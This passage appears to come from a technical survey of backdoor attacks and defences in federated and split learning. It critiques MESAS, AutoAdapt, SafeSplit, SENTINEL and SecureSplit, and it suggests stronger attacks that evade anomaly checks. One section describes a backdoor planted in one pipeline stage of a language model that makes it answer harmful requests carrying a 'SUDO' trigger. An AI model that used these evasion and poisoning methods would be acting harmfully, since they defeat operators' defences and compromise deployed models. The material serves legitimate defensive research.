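*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares each client's model with the global model using cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all parameters. Changes of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have Euclidean length 5, but their Manhattan lengths are 7 and 5. Together, the two distances therefore indicate whether an update spreads its changes over many parameters or concentrates them in a few.

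For each metric, the server adds up the differences between one client's value and everybody else's. This gives client $i$ a list of three numbers, $x_i'$, which the server combines into one score:

$$\delta_i = \sqrt{x_i'^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} x_i'}$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these numbers across the round's clients. Multiplying by its inverse puts the metrics on a common scale and keeps two closely related metrics from being counted twice. The weights adjust to the data in each round. The server then averages the updates that diverge least. The paper's text describes these as the updates with high scores, although the formula generally gives higher scores to more divergent ones.

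The example of (3, 4) and (5, 0) is a better argument for using both Manhattan and Euclidean distances than the theoretical one Huang and colleagues give. They argue that in high dimensions, the gap between the largest and smallest Manhattan distances grows faster than the same gap for Euclidean distances, by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ parameters. But Manhattan distances are also larger by about $\sqrt{d}$, so the gap is no larger in relative terms, and the scoring formula removes differences of scale anyway.

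Multi-Metrics kept the attack success rate to 3.06% in the hardest test, which used the projected attack on rare inputs from *Attack of the Tails*. That attack dates from 2020 and controls only the Euclidean distance. Huang and colleagues' threat model allows for an attacker who knows the defence, and such an attacker would tailor the update to all three metrics.

### MESAS: six metrics and a series of statistical tests

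Krauß and Dmitrienko's own defence, MESAS, uses six metrics, which the server computes for the whole model and for each layer:

| Metric | Value for each client |
|---|---|
| COS | Cosine distance between the client's model and the global model |
| EUCL | Euclidean length of the update |
| COUNT | Number of parameters that the client increased |
| VAR | Variance of the parameters in the client's model |
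| MIN | Smallest non-zero change in any parameter |
| MAX | Largest change in any parameter |

The server then goes through the metrics one by one:

1. It finds the median of the clients' values and lists how far the other values lie from it, with one list for those above and one for those below.
2. It compares the two lists with three standard tests, one for equal means, one for equal variances and one for equal distributions. It also looks for values more than three standard deviations out.
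3. If a result is statistically significant, it splits the values into two clusters and marks the models in the smaller one as malicious.
4. After checking every metric, it removes the marked models and starts again, until no test gives a significant result.

Suppose seven clients have the values 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 20 and 21. The median is 12. The values below it are 3, 2 and 1 away, an average of 2, and those above it are 1, 8 and 9 away, an average of 6. Honest values should scatter about equally on both sides, so a large enough imbalance suggests an attack. The smaller cluster would contain 20 and 21. If the tests find nothing, the server keeps every client.

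Krauß and Dmitrienko call the need for a significance threshold the main limitation of MESAS. They use 0.0001 for IID data, 0.001 when each client's data favour certain classes, and 0.03 when the distributions also differ freely between clients. An operator therefore has to know roughly how the clients' data differ, although federated learning hides those data. The loosest threshold may also lead the server to exclude honest clients. Three tests on six metrics, for seven layers and the whole model, make 144 comparisons, and at a threshold of 0.03 about four would look significant by chance.

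The metrics are chosen so that adjusting an update to satisfy one can disturb another. Rescaling an update to a normal length changes the angle between the client's model and the global one. An attacker who corrects the angle may change COUNT, the number of parameters that increased. COUNT is also hard to train on, because it uses the sign of each change, and the gradient of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. MIN and MAX each depend on one parameter at a time, so when training reduces the largest change, the second largest takes its place.

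### How MESAS did against adaptive attacks

Krauß and Dmitrienko tested MESAS and other defences with what they call a strong adaptive adversary. This attacker adds a loss for each metric and multiplies these losses by constants so that they all start out equally large. It can also copy parameters from a benign model into the poisoned one. In the main experiments, nine of 20 clients were malicious and trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with a small square as the trigger. The attack success rates were:

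| Rule | Standard attack | More poisoned data, benign last layer | Distance matched to benign models | Standard attack, very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 42.9% | 63.5% | 83.7% | 77.4% |
| FoolsGold | 1.9% | 63.5% | 1.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.1% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 89.6% |
| FLAME | 79.2% | 88.8% | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| FLTrust | 23.1% | 45.5% | 74.7% | 81.6% |
| MESAS | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

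FoolsGold examines only the last layer. It removed the backdoor until the attacker copied that layer from a benign model. MESAS was the only rule in the table that worked in every column. It took 24 seconds per round, compared with 8 for FLAME.

These attacks were poor tests of MESAS, however, because they targeted other defences. The standard attack was also weak. Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful above 60%, and this one didn't reach that level even under plain averaging with IID data. MESAS also passed tests with five other kinds of backdoor, but two of those succeeded less than 7% of the time without any defence.

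The attack they designed for MESAS is more informative. They brought COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX into the benign range together, but only after rescaling the losses, and VAR and COUNT then revealed the attack. In a few experiments they also adapted VAR, which greatly reduced main-task accuracy, but they never adapted COUNT as well.

This is evidence of a dilemma for an attacker who relies on gradients, but an attacker can also change the signs of parameter updates without using gradients. COUNT treats a parameter that rose by a millionth the same as one that rose by a tenth. Suppose a poisoned model increased 520,000 of a million parameters, and no benign model increased more than 510,000. The attacker could turn the 10,000 smallest increases into decreases of the same size. COUNT would then be in range, EUCL, MIN and MAX would stay the same, and the model would hardly change. *On the Vulnerability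 of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) describes an attack that edits parameters directly. It flips the signs of about 1% of the weights, chosen from the least important, to make a network react to the trigger before training it further. An evaluation of MESAS should include an edit of this kind.

The weakest result for MESAS was an attack success rate of 41.6%, in an experiment with very uneven data in the first round of federated training. Averaging only the honest models gave 38.0%, so most of the 41.6% probably reflects a poor model that confuses the classes even without an attack.

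### Why one fixed α is not enough

Most evaluators still tested their defences with the α-weighted loss of 2018. Krauß and colleagues (a team that includes both designers of MESAS) examined why it does badly against several tests. Dividing that loss by $\alpha$ gives

$$L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\, L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

which is the task loss plus a penalty of fixed strength. An $\alpha$ of 0.3 corresponds to a strength of 2.3, and an $\alpha$ of 0.01 to 99.

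One problem is that the formula has no natural way to express a range. Honest models differ, so a defence accepts a range of values for each metric, and it can flag a model for being too close to the global model as well as too far from it. The attacker wants a penalty that is zero within the range and pushes the model back into it from either side.

The formula also does not give the tests separate weights. Krauß and Dmitrienko give the example of a task loss of 10 and two anomaly losses of 1 and 0.0001. Training hardly affects the loss of 0.0001 because it is already close to zero, even if it is far outside the range that the defence accepts. No choice of $\alpha$ corrects this, since $\alpha$ multiplies both anomaly losses by the same factor.

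Making the penalty very strong causes a third problem. In the one-parameter example, the task loss is $(w-1)^2$ and the defence accepts $w$ up to 0.3. Suppose the attacker uses a penalty that is zero inside the range:

$$(w-1)^2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,\ w-0.3)^2$$

The minimum is at $w = 0.65$ for $\rho = 2$, at 0.314 for $\rho = 100$ and at 0.301 for $\rho = 1{,}000$. It reaches 0.3 only as $\rho$ goes to infinity, and training becomes unstable long before that. With $\rho = 1{,}000$ and a learning rate of 0.01, a single step would take $w$ from 0.65 to −2.84. Krauß and colleagues call this ill-conditioning, and it also occurs in the weighted loss as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

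### AutoAdapt: learning the ranges and staying inside them

AutoAdapt, Krauß and colleagues' alternative, replaces the search for $\alpha$ with a procedure that the attacker repeats in each round of federated training:

1. The malicious clients first train benign models on their clean data.
2. They compute every metric that the defence uses and take the lowest and highest values as the accepted range. Two benign models are enough to define one.
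3. They turn each range into two inequalities. For the cosine distance $c$, these are $c_{\min} - c \le 0$ and $c - c_{\max} \le 0$.
4. They train the poisoned model without any constraint for most of the local training, so that it learns the backdoor.
5. They continue training with the constraints until the model satisfies them.
6. They submit the best model found, which is the one that violates the fewest constraints. If several are tied, they choose the one with the smallest total penalty.

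The fifth step uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, a standard method for minimising a function under constraints. If $f$ is the task loss and $h_j \le 0$ is the $j$-th constraint, the attacker minimises

$$f(w) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_j \left(\max(0,\ \mu_j + \rho\, h_j(w))^2 - \mu_j^2\right)$$

Each constraint has its own multiplier $\mu_j$, which starts at zero. After each step, the attacker adds $\rho h_j(w)$ to $\mu_j$ if the model still violates the constraint. The penalty for violating that constraint therefore grows while $\rho$ stays moderate.

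In the example there is one constraint, $h(w) = w - 0.3$. With $\rho = 2$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2(w-1) + \mu + 2(w-0.3) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{2.6-\mu}{4}$$

The first solution, with $\mu = 0$, is 0.65. It exceeds the limit by 0.35, so $\mu$ rises to 0.7, and so on:

| Step | $\mu$ | Solution $w$ | Excess over 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
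| 3 | 1.05 | 0.3875 | 0.0875 |
| 4 | 1.225 | 0.34375 | 0.04375 |

The excess halves each time, and $\mu$ approaches 1.4, the force needed to balance the pull of the task loss at $w = 0.3$. The attacker reaches this balance without trying any values of $\alpha$.

In this example the solutions approach the limit from above but never reach it, so Krauß and colleagues suggest training towards a slightly narrower range than the real one. If the attacker aims for 0.28, the sixth solution is 0.291, which the defence accepts and is enough for the backdoor to work.

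AutoAdapt departs from the textbook method by resetting the multiplier $\mu_j$ to zero as soon as the model satisfies a constraint. Otherwise, a large multiplier for the upper limit could push the model past the lower one. But the reset also removes what was keeping the model in range, so the model may drift out again until the multiplier has built back up. Krauß and colleagues observed this in one run, and AutoAdapt soon corrected it. This is a good reason to submit the best model found so far instead of the last one.

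AutoAdapt sets $\rho$ automatically when the constraints come into force. It makes the initial penalty as large as the task loss, unless that would take $\rho$ above 10, the maximum. With a single metric, $\rho$ adjusts for a change of units unless it reaches that limit. With several metrics, a shared $\rho$ still gives more weight to those with larger values, because their multipliers grow faster.

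### Twenty-eight constraints

Krauß and colleagues again used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The data were IID, with 2,560 images per client. The backdoor made the model classify green cars as birds.

Adapting the cosine distance of the whole model took four to seven batches of 64 images. Adapting the Euclidean distance as well took five to 15 batches. In the hardest experiment, the attacker adapted both distances in each of seven layers, a total of 28 constraints, which took two to four passes through the data. The model missed two constraints, but the remaining penalty was about $10^{-5}$, which Krauß and colleagues consider too small for an outlier test to detect. The backdoor worked 100% of the time in the combined model. The weighted loss had failed when the attacker used it to adapt every layer.

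This shows that using many tests need not put the attacker in a dilemma. The 28 inequalities restrict only 14 numbers, while ResNet-18 has about eleven million parameters, which leaves plenty of room for a backdoor. Tests that measure something a backdoor needs would restrict the attacker far more than additional distances do.

AutoAdapt also got past clustering by cosine distance, FoolsGold, Krum and Multi-Krum. The attack success rate was 100% under clustering, where the server discarded one honest model and no poisoned ones, and under Krum and Multi-Krum, which selected only poisoned models. The results for Krum are less impressive than they seem, because its guarantee allows at most eight malicious clients out of 20. In Krauß and Dmitrienko's similar experiment, Krum had already let through a non-adaptive backdoor.

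One client's local training took 10.9 seconds without any adaptation, 25.5 seconds with the weighted loss at a single $\alpha$, and 229 seconds for a full search over the nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. When the constraints applied only to the last of ten passes, AutoAdapt took 14.6 seconds, about 15 times faster than the full search. With three constrained passes it took 20.5 seconds, which is 11 times faster than the full search. The 20.5-second figure is closer to what the 28 constraints required.

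### Where AutoAdapt may fall short

Nine malicious clients out of 20, the largest possible minority, contribute 45% of the average and give the attacker nine benign models from which to estimate the ranges. The estimate can still be off. If all 20 benign models came from the same distribution, one of the attacker's nine would have the highest value in 45% of cases, and the attacker's upper limit would then be above every honest client's value. This matters because AutoAdapt's models tend to end up at the edge of the range, where the constraint weakens the backdoor least. Krauß and colleagues suggest giving each malicious client a slightly different range so that the models don't bunch together.

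Nearly all the experiments used IID data. In the one non-IID experiment, each client's data favoured one main class, with a strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 (IID) to 1 (only the main class). AutoAdapt still satisfied every constraint, but needed up to three passes. Krauß and colleagues found the number of passes surprising, since more varied honest models allow a wider range. They attribute it to the backdoor also pushing the metrics further out. An attacker with only one or two clients, whose data are unlike everybody else's, would find the range harder to estimate.

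AutoAdapt also needs a differentiable loss function, so it cannot directly use COUNT, which depends on the sign function. An attacker would have to replace the sign function with a smooth approximation or edit the signs after training. Krauß and colleagues did not test AutoAdapt on MESAS or FLAME, so it is unknown whether a better optimiser would have overcome the difficulties of the earlier attack on MESAS. Against a defence that combines metrics into one score, such as Multi-Metrics, the attacker must also constrain that score, because values that are normal separately can be unusual in combination.

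### Moving a poisoned update towards the honest ones

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, found a simpler way past FLAME. The min-max attack of 2021 starts from the average honest update and moves away from it as far as the honest updates' spread allows. Yang and colleagues start from a finished backdoor update $g^p$ and move it towards the honest average $g^b$:

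$$g^c = g^p + \gamma\,(g^b - g^p)$$

They search for the smallest $\gamma$ that keeps the update's largest distance to any honest update within the largest distance between two honest updates. In the five-client example, the honest average is (2, 1.75) and the largest distance between two honest updates is 2. If the backdoor update is (0, 4), the smallest acceptable $\gamma$ is about 0.57, which gives (1.14, 2.72) and keeps 43% of the update's original deviation from the honest average.

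For FLAME, Yang and colleagues first project the update into a ball to avoid clipping. They then use angles instead of distances, and restore the update's length after turning it. If the attacker can't see the honest updates, its own clients' benign updates take their place. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where the baseline is an attack that splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one of them:

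| Malicious clients | Baseline | Knows FLAME and the honest updates | Knows neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 65% | 48% |
| 5% | 13% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 79% | 54% |
| 20% | 27% | 79% | 63% |

Main-task accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the 71% reached without an attack. The attack also needed far fewer malicious clients than were used in the experiments with AutoAdapt.

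Yang and colleagues describe a version of FLAME that clips before it clusters and adds no noise, so their results may overstate how well the attack works against the full defence. Krauß and Dmitrienko's version included noise and also failed, but 45% of the clients were malicious. Testing Yang and colleagues' attack against the full defence, with only a few per cent of clients malicious, would show whether it still works.

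FLDetector was harder to attack directly. It predicts each update from the client's previous one and the latest change in the global model, then averages the prediction errors over several rounds. Yang and colleagues couldn't easily include this history in their optimisation, so they used the general attack, which uses no knowledge of the defence or the honest updates. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded 25% of the time with 5% of clients malicious and 72% with 10%. Malicious and honest clients had similar prediction errors, so FLDetector could not use those errors to tell them apart.

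A defence with a single test did better when attackers were few. In MDAM, each client sends a running average of its gradients, and the server averages the group of vectors that lie closest together, leaving out as many clients as it assumes to be malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, with 10% of clients malicious, Yang and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded 1% of the time against MDAM, compared with 95% against FLAME. With 20% malicious, its success rate against MDAM rose to 99%.

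These attackers must estimate the accepted range from their own clients when they cannot see the honest updates. Fenaux and colleagues later removed that uncertainty by attacking FLAME and Multi-Metrics with a full-information adversary.

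## Split learning, 2025 to 2026: training the inspected part on benign data only

In U-shaped split learning, the server can inspect only the backbone, because the clients keep the head and tail. An attacker can therefore try *benign-only training*, in which it trains the backbone on clean data so the backbone looks normal, and places the backdoor in the parts the server never sees.

Rieger and colleagues tested SafeSplit against such an attack. The attack failed, but it also failed with no defence in place, so the result is not evidence that SafeSplit stops it. Whether a better version of the attack would work depends largely on how much of the network the clients hold.

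### Checking each client before the next one starts

When clients train one after another, a backdoor can spread. If the third of ten clients poisons the model and the server checks only at the end of the round, the seven clients after it have trained on a poisoned model, and the server has to discard their work too. Repeating the round doesn't solve this, because a malicious client that behaved well the first time can attack during the repeat. The server therefore has to judge each client's work before the next client starts.

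SafeSplit keeps the backbones that the last $N$ clients produced, where $N$ is the number of clients. Each time a client finishes, the server computes two scores for every stored backbone.

The *frequency score* is based on the change a client made to the backbone, $B_t - B_{t-1}$. The server applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a grid of numbers as a mixture of wave patterns, and keeps only the low-frequency patterns. Earlier research had found that these change most when a network starts learning something new. A backdoor contradicts what honest clients have taught the model, so Rieger and colleagues expect it to cause large low-frequency changes. The score adds up the distances from the client's change to the $N/2 + 1$ most similar changes, much as Krum does.

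The *rotational score* is based on the angle between successive backbones:

$$\theta_t = \arccos\frac{B_t \cdot B_{t-1}}{\lVert B_t\rVert\,\lVert B_{t-1}\rVert}, \qquad R_t = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}}{2\pi\,\Delta t}$$

A backbone passes if both its scores are among the $N/2 + 1$ lowest. If the latest one fails, the server restores the most recent stored backbone that passes and tells the next client to use the matching head and tail. The rejected client may train again in the next round, in case the server misjudged it.

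With ten clients, at most six stored backbones can pass at any time, even if every client is honest. The server therefore sometimes discards honest clients' work, which may help explain why SafeSplit lowered main-task accuracy from 69.3% to 66.6% when nobody attacked.

The rotational score depends on the size of an update, although Rieger and colleagues argue that it is robust to size because it measures only orientation. Their argument would hold for the angle between two updates, but the formula compares whole backbones. If the backbone is (10, 0), a change of (0, 1) turns it by 5.7 degrees and a change of (0, 2) by 11.3 degrees, so an attacker can lower the angle by making smaller changes. The formula also measures how much the angle has grown since the previous client. If successive angles are 2, 2, 9 and 8 degrees, the last client gets the lowest score, although it turned the backbone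 almost as far as the client before it. An evaluator should therefore try two malicious clients in a row.

### Less poisoned data, and penalties for standing out

The main experiments used ten clients, two of them malicious, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each client drew 80% of its data from all classes and the rest from one main class. The backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. For the adaptive tests, Rieger and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in the malicious clients' data, then added a penalty on rotational distance to the loss, using the α-weighted formula of 2018:

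| Attack | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, SafeSplit | Main-task accuracy, no defence | Main-task accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% poisoned data | 85.3% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| 50% poisoned data | 88.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| 75% poisoned data | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| 100% poisoned data | 24.0% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 64.5% |
| Rotation penalty, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
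| Rotation penalty, α = 0.5 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 66.4% | 64.1% |
| Rotation penalty, α = 0.75 | 51.3% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 63.9% |

The attack was strongest when 50% of the data was poisoned, even though poisoning less data should weaken the backdoor while making the backbone look more normal. Rieger and colleagues suggest that more poisoned data makes the model overfit to the target label, a change that honest clients can easily reverse. These runs are good evidence for SafeSplit, since the same attacks worked without it. But the attack lost almost none of its strength at 25%, so poisoning only 5% or 10% might still plant a backdoor while changing the backbone much less. The 75% row also matches the results of the paper's standard attack, which was therefore much weaker than it could have been.

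For the rotation penalty, Rieger and colleagues gave the attacker the server's current backbone as a reference. They acknowledge that this goes beyond their threat model, since a real attacker would have to break into the server or approximate the backbone by training a substitute on its own data. SafeSplit also reduced the attack's success rate to 0% when the attacker used a separately trained backbone instead.

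The penalty may have given the attacker more power than a client has. The formula adds it directly to the loss, but a client influences the backbone only through what it sends across the cuts, and a penalty on the backbone's parameters doesn't pass through them. A real client would have to find messages that push the backbone the way the penalty would.

However, all three values of α were probably too high, since the backdoor worked until SafeSplit removed it. At α = 0.25 the attack was still slightly more successful than the standard one, so the penalty had not weakened it, and the obvious next step was to try lower values such as 0.1 or 0.01. Rieger and colleagues instead chose 0.5 for their later experiments because it gave the best backdoor without a defence, although 0.25 did slightly better in their own results. But an attacker who wants to get past SafeSplit should choose α by how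 close the backbone comes to passing.

The next attack penalised distance in the frequency scores. With α near 1, SafeSplit detected the backdoor, and with α near 0 the attacker failed to plant one. Values near 0.5 produced a model that Rieger and colleagues call "scrambled", and SafeSplit detected it from its rotational score. They explain that even small changes in the slow waves can alter the parameters greatly. This explanation is doubtful in general, because the transform in its usual form preserves lengths, so a small change in the waves makes an equally small change in the parameters. The penalty may instead have left the fast waves free to change, which would also rotate the backbone.

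Penalising both scores together also gave 0%, whether the attacker used the starting backbone or a benign trained one as its reference. A penalty on plain Euclidean distance, which keeps all parameters near the reference, gave the same result. Rieger and colleagues think the optimiser has to compromise between hiding the backdoor and learning it, and that this compromise still leaves traces. They may be right, but the fixed weight may also have been wrong, and AutoAdapt would be a better test. The attacker would still have to estimate which scores will pass, since those depend on other clients' backbones.

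### A backdoor in the tail alone

In the benign-only attack, malicious clients alternated between clean batches and batches that also contained backdoor examples. The clean batches trained the whole network as usual. For the mixed batches, the client sent the features through the server's backbone and computed the loss, but applied the gradient only to the tail and sent no gradient back to the server. The backbone and head therefore learned only from clean data.

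Rieger and colleagues accept that such a backbone would look inconspicuous. An unchanged backbone might even score better under SafeSplit than those from honest clients. If honest clients' changes all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, they are about 1.41 apart, while a change of zero is only 1 away from each of them and so gets a better frequency score. It also turns the backbone by zero degrees. If the backdoor had worked, SafeSplit would probably have failed to detect it.

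The attack had a 0% success rate even without SafeSplit. Rieger and colleagues still list it among the attacks that SafeSplit successfully mitigated, and conclude that changing the backbone is "essential" for planting a backdoor. One failed attempt cannot support so general a claim, especially when the tail had so little capacity.

The tail of their ResNet-18 is a single layer with 5,130 of the model's 11.2 million parameters, or 0.05%. It receives 512 features from the backbone and computes one weighted sum for each of the ten classes, so it can react to the trigger only if the backbone already represents the trigger in those features.

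A version with two features makes this concrete. Let the first feature indicate a car and the second indicate stripes, so that an ordinary car gives (1, 0) and a striped one gives (1, $s$). The tail puts "car" ahead of "bird" by 2 points for an ordinary car. To reverse this for striped cars, the attacker adds a weight $c$ from the stripe feature to the bird score, and needs

$$c\,s > 2$$

If the backbone responds strongly to stripes, with $s = 1$, any weight above 2 is enough. If $s = 0.01$, the weight must exceed 200, and an ordinary car with a stray value of 0.02 in that feature is also classified as a bird. If $s = 0$, no weight works. Training on clean data does little to make the backbone separate striped backgrounds from others, because the stripes don't help to identify a car.

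Several stronger versions of the tail-only attack would be easy to run. One could use a red rectangle instead of stripes. The rectangle reached a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary attack without a defence, and a clean backbone may represent it more clearly. Another version could use VGG11, another network in the paper, whose tail has 4.2 million parameters, or 31% of the total. A third could move the cuts in ResNet-18, as Rieger and colleagues did to test the ordinary attack with backbones of different sizes.

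The attacker can also use the head. In the test, the head learned only from clean batches, but an attacker with a copy of the backbone can train the head and tail together on its own computer, keeping the copy fixed. The head would learn to turn the trigger into features that the backbone passes on strongly, and the server would receive no poisoned batches. Rieger and colleagues already assumed that the attacker knows the backbone, so this attack needs no further assumptions.

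### How large a part a backdoor needs

Research on federated learning offers a direct way to find out where a backdoor sits. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, trained a clean model, continued training a copy on poisoned data, and then exchanged layers between the two:

1. They replaced one layer of the poisoned model at a time with the clean version and measured how far the attack success rate fell.
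2. They ranked the layers by this fall.
3. They copied poisoned layers into the clean model in that order until its attack success rate came close to the poisoned model's.

In a five-layer image network, the backdoor stopped working without the poisoned version of the first fully connected layer, and swapping only that layer into the clean model made it respond to the trigger. Zhuang and colleagues also found small sets of critical layers in ResNet-18 and VGG-19. They suggest that later layers matter more because they combine simple features such as edges into whole objects.

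However, a single layer can hold most of a network's parameters. *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) lists the layer sizes of such a five-layer network, and by those sizes the critical layer holds about 98% of the parameters. The result therefore doesn't imply that a tail with 0.05% of the parameters can hold a backdoor.

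Zhuang and colleagues used their analysis to build an attack that poisons only the critical layers and sets the others to an average of the malicious clients' benign models. The attacker simulates the server's filter and poisons fewer layers until the update passes. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 10% of clients malicious, FLAME and Multi-Krum accepted at least 93% of these updates, but less than 6% of ordinary backdoored ones. Unlike SafeSplit, both defences had access to the poisoned layers, but they missed the attack because they compared whole models, in which a few unusual layers made little difference.

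Exchanging layers can also fail because a poisoned layer has learned to work with the features of a poisoned network. Foroughi and colleagues therefore freeze the clean layers after the exchange and train the poisoned ones a little longer on triggered data. Their attack reached a 97% success rate against FLAME on ResNet-18, with main-task accuracy of 72%. It reached an 88% success rate against Multi-Krum on VGG-19, compared with 57% for Zhuang and colleagues' attack.

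A federated-learning attacker can choose which layers to poison, but in split learning this depends on where the network is cut. An evaluator could still use the same exchange of layers to test SafeSplit. They would poison a whole network, put its head and tail around a clean backbone, train those two parts further with the backbone frozen, and measure the attack success rate. Repeating this with different cuts would show how much of the network the clients can hold before training the backbone only on benign data becomes a threat.

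*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) already provides an example of a backdoor confined to the middle of a language model. The paper studies *pipeline parallelism*, in which different computers hold successive groups of layers, called stages, and pass intermediate results forward and gradients back. The attacker held the second of four stages of Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model, and never saw the users' text or the model's answers.

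Before the joint training began, the attacker took the public base model, froze the other three stages, and trained its own stage to make the model answer harmful requests that ended with the word "SUDO". It saved the difference between the stage's new and old parameters. While the group was fine-tuning the model on financial conversations, the attacker added a tenth of this difference to its stage every 25 steps, ten times in all.

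The fine-tuned model answered 94% of unsafe requests that contained the trigger, compared with 20% after fine-tuning without an attack. The loss on financial conversations hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time, whereas the same training erased a backdoor that the attacker had added all at once. The experiment used one small model and no defence, but it shows that a backdoor can fit into four of a model's sixteen layers while the rest of the network is trained only on ordinary data.

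### SENTINEL and an attacker that copies its average

A defence for pipelines has to work with the signals between stages. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the stages. Several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches. The verifier keeps a running average of their signals and measures each new signal's distance from it in four ways. It flags distances outside the normal range and bans workers whose signals repeatedly fall outside it. The defence assumes that the first and last stages are honest, that most workers at every other stage are honest, and that training starts with honest workers only.

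In Dolatabadi and colleagues' adaptive attack, malicious workers keep their own running average, with the same settings as the verifier's. They send an old value of that average, shifted towards a fixed target, with random noise added. In a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model and a quarter of the workers malicious at each attacked stage, the attack raised the final loss from about 3.8 to 7.8 without SENTINEL. With SENTINEL, the loss stayed at about 3.8, and the verifiers flagged every malicious worker and no honest ones.

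This test is more informative than SafeSplit's tail-only attack because its attack did serious damage without the defence. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the attack's failure against SENTINEL to the honest majority, which keeps the true average away from the attacker's version. The attack may also have failed because SENTINEL flags signals that are unusually close to the average. If the middle half of honest distances lies between 9 and 11, with a median of 10, the standard rule accepts distances between 7 and 13. A near-copy of the average, at distance 2, would be flagged as too close, since honest signals from single batches vary much more. A better attacker would start from an honest signal and look for the most harmful change that keeps all four distances in range.

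Even some non-adaptive attacks stayed within the limits. When malicious workers flipped the signs of a random 1% of the gradient values, SENTINEL detected none of these workers and the loss rose to 3.99, raising perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 19%. Dolatabadi and colleagues regard the damage from undetected attacks as limited, and their theorem bounds it in proportion to the detection threshold, but many operators would want to avoid an increase of this size.

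SENTINEL aims to prevent disruption, and its designers list backdoors as a remaining threat. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues would be a difficult case for SENTINEL because the trigger need not appear during joint training, so the verifiers would see only how the poisoned stage responds to ordinary text. That attacker was the only one holding its stage, but in SENTINEL's setting several workers hold synchronised copies, and the other workers might dilute the change.

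### SecureSplit and a search for the strongest trigger

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defends a different form of split learning, in which each client holds different features of the same examples. For instance, one company might know customers' incomes and another their repayments. The clients train in parallel and send *embeddings*, the outputs of their parts of the network, to a server that holds the labels and the remaining layers.

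SecureSplit compresses the combined embeddings to two dimensions, then expands them with a non-linear transformation, which should separate poisoned examples from clean ones. It then finds the coordinate-wise median and the smallest radius around it that contains half the embeddings. It enlarges this radius, by less when the embeddings vary more, and discards any embeddings outside it.

The adaptive attacker knows the median and the radius, and runs a binary search for the largest trigger strength at which a poisoned embedding still falls within that radius of the median. For example, if strength 4 fails, it tries 2, then 3 if 2 passes. With one malicious client out of four on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 79% without a defence and 8% with SecureSplit. With three malicious clients out of eight, the rates were 97% and 14%. The 14% was the highest rate any of the five attacks achieved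 against SecureSplit in that setting.

Unlike SafeSplit's weighted penalties, this search uses the defence's actual decision rule and needs no α. But it changes only the trigger's strength, not its direction. It also assumes that if one strength passes the defence, every smaller one does too. That may not hold, because the compression step arranges all the embeddings together, so a change to one can move the others. A search over many strengths and directions would be more convincing.

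The low success rate also has two possible explanations. Either the search failed to get most of the poisoned embeddings past the filter, or the filter accepted them but their triggers were too weak to work. In the second case, a better direction might help the attacker. Dou and colleagues report accuracy and attack success, which don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Dou and colleagues also adapted SecureSplit to the U-shaped setting and compared it with SafeSplit. They used ten clients, two of them malicious, and the backdoor attack from Rieger and colleagues' paper. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 94% without a defence, 32% with SafeSplit and 4% with SecureSplit. Rieger and colleagues had reported at most 0.3% for SafeSplit on this dataset. The 32% figure comes from the designers of a competing defence, and differences in the network or the implementation may explain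 it, but the discrepancy is a reason to repeat the original experiments before relying on them.

In this adaptation, SecureSplit filters the features that pass from the head to the backbone. It could therefore inspect the poisoned batches that Rieger and colleagues' tail-only attacker sent through the server. An attacker who trained the head and tail against its own copy of the backbone would send only clean batches during training, so SecureSplit would have no poisoned features to filter.

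## 2025 to 2026: attackers who see every honest update, and defences that filter and then repair

The full-information adversary of Fenaux and colleagues knows the server's rule and reads the honest updates, so it can run the server's calculation itself and check in advance whether an update will pass.

This adversary broke several well-known defences, in some cases with one malicious client out of 20. The researchers then tried to stop it with two-stage defences, in which the server filters or limits updates during training, then repairs the finished model by training it further on clean data.

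### Two thresholds and the gap between them

The case for two stages starts from the distance between the average honest update and the average poisoned one in a given round:

$$\delta = \lVert\, \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{honest}}] - \mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{poisoned}}]\, \rVert_2$$

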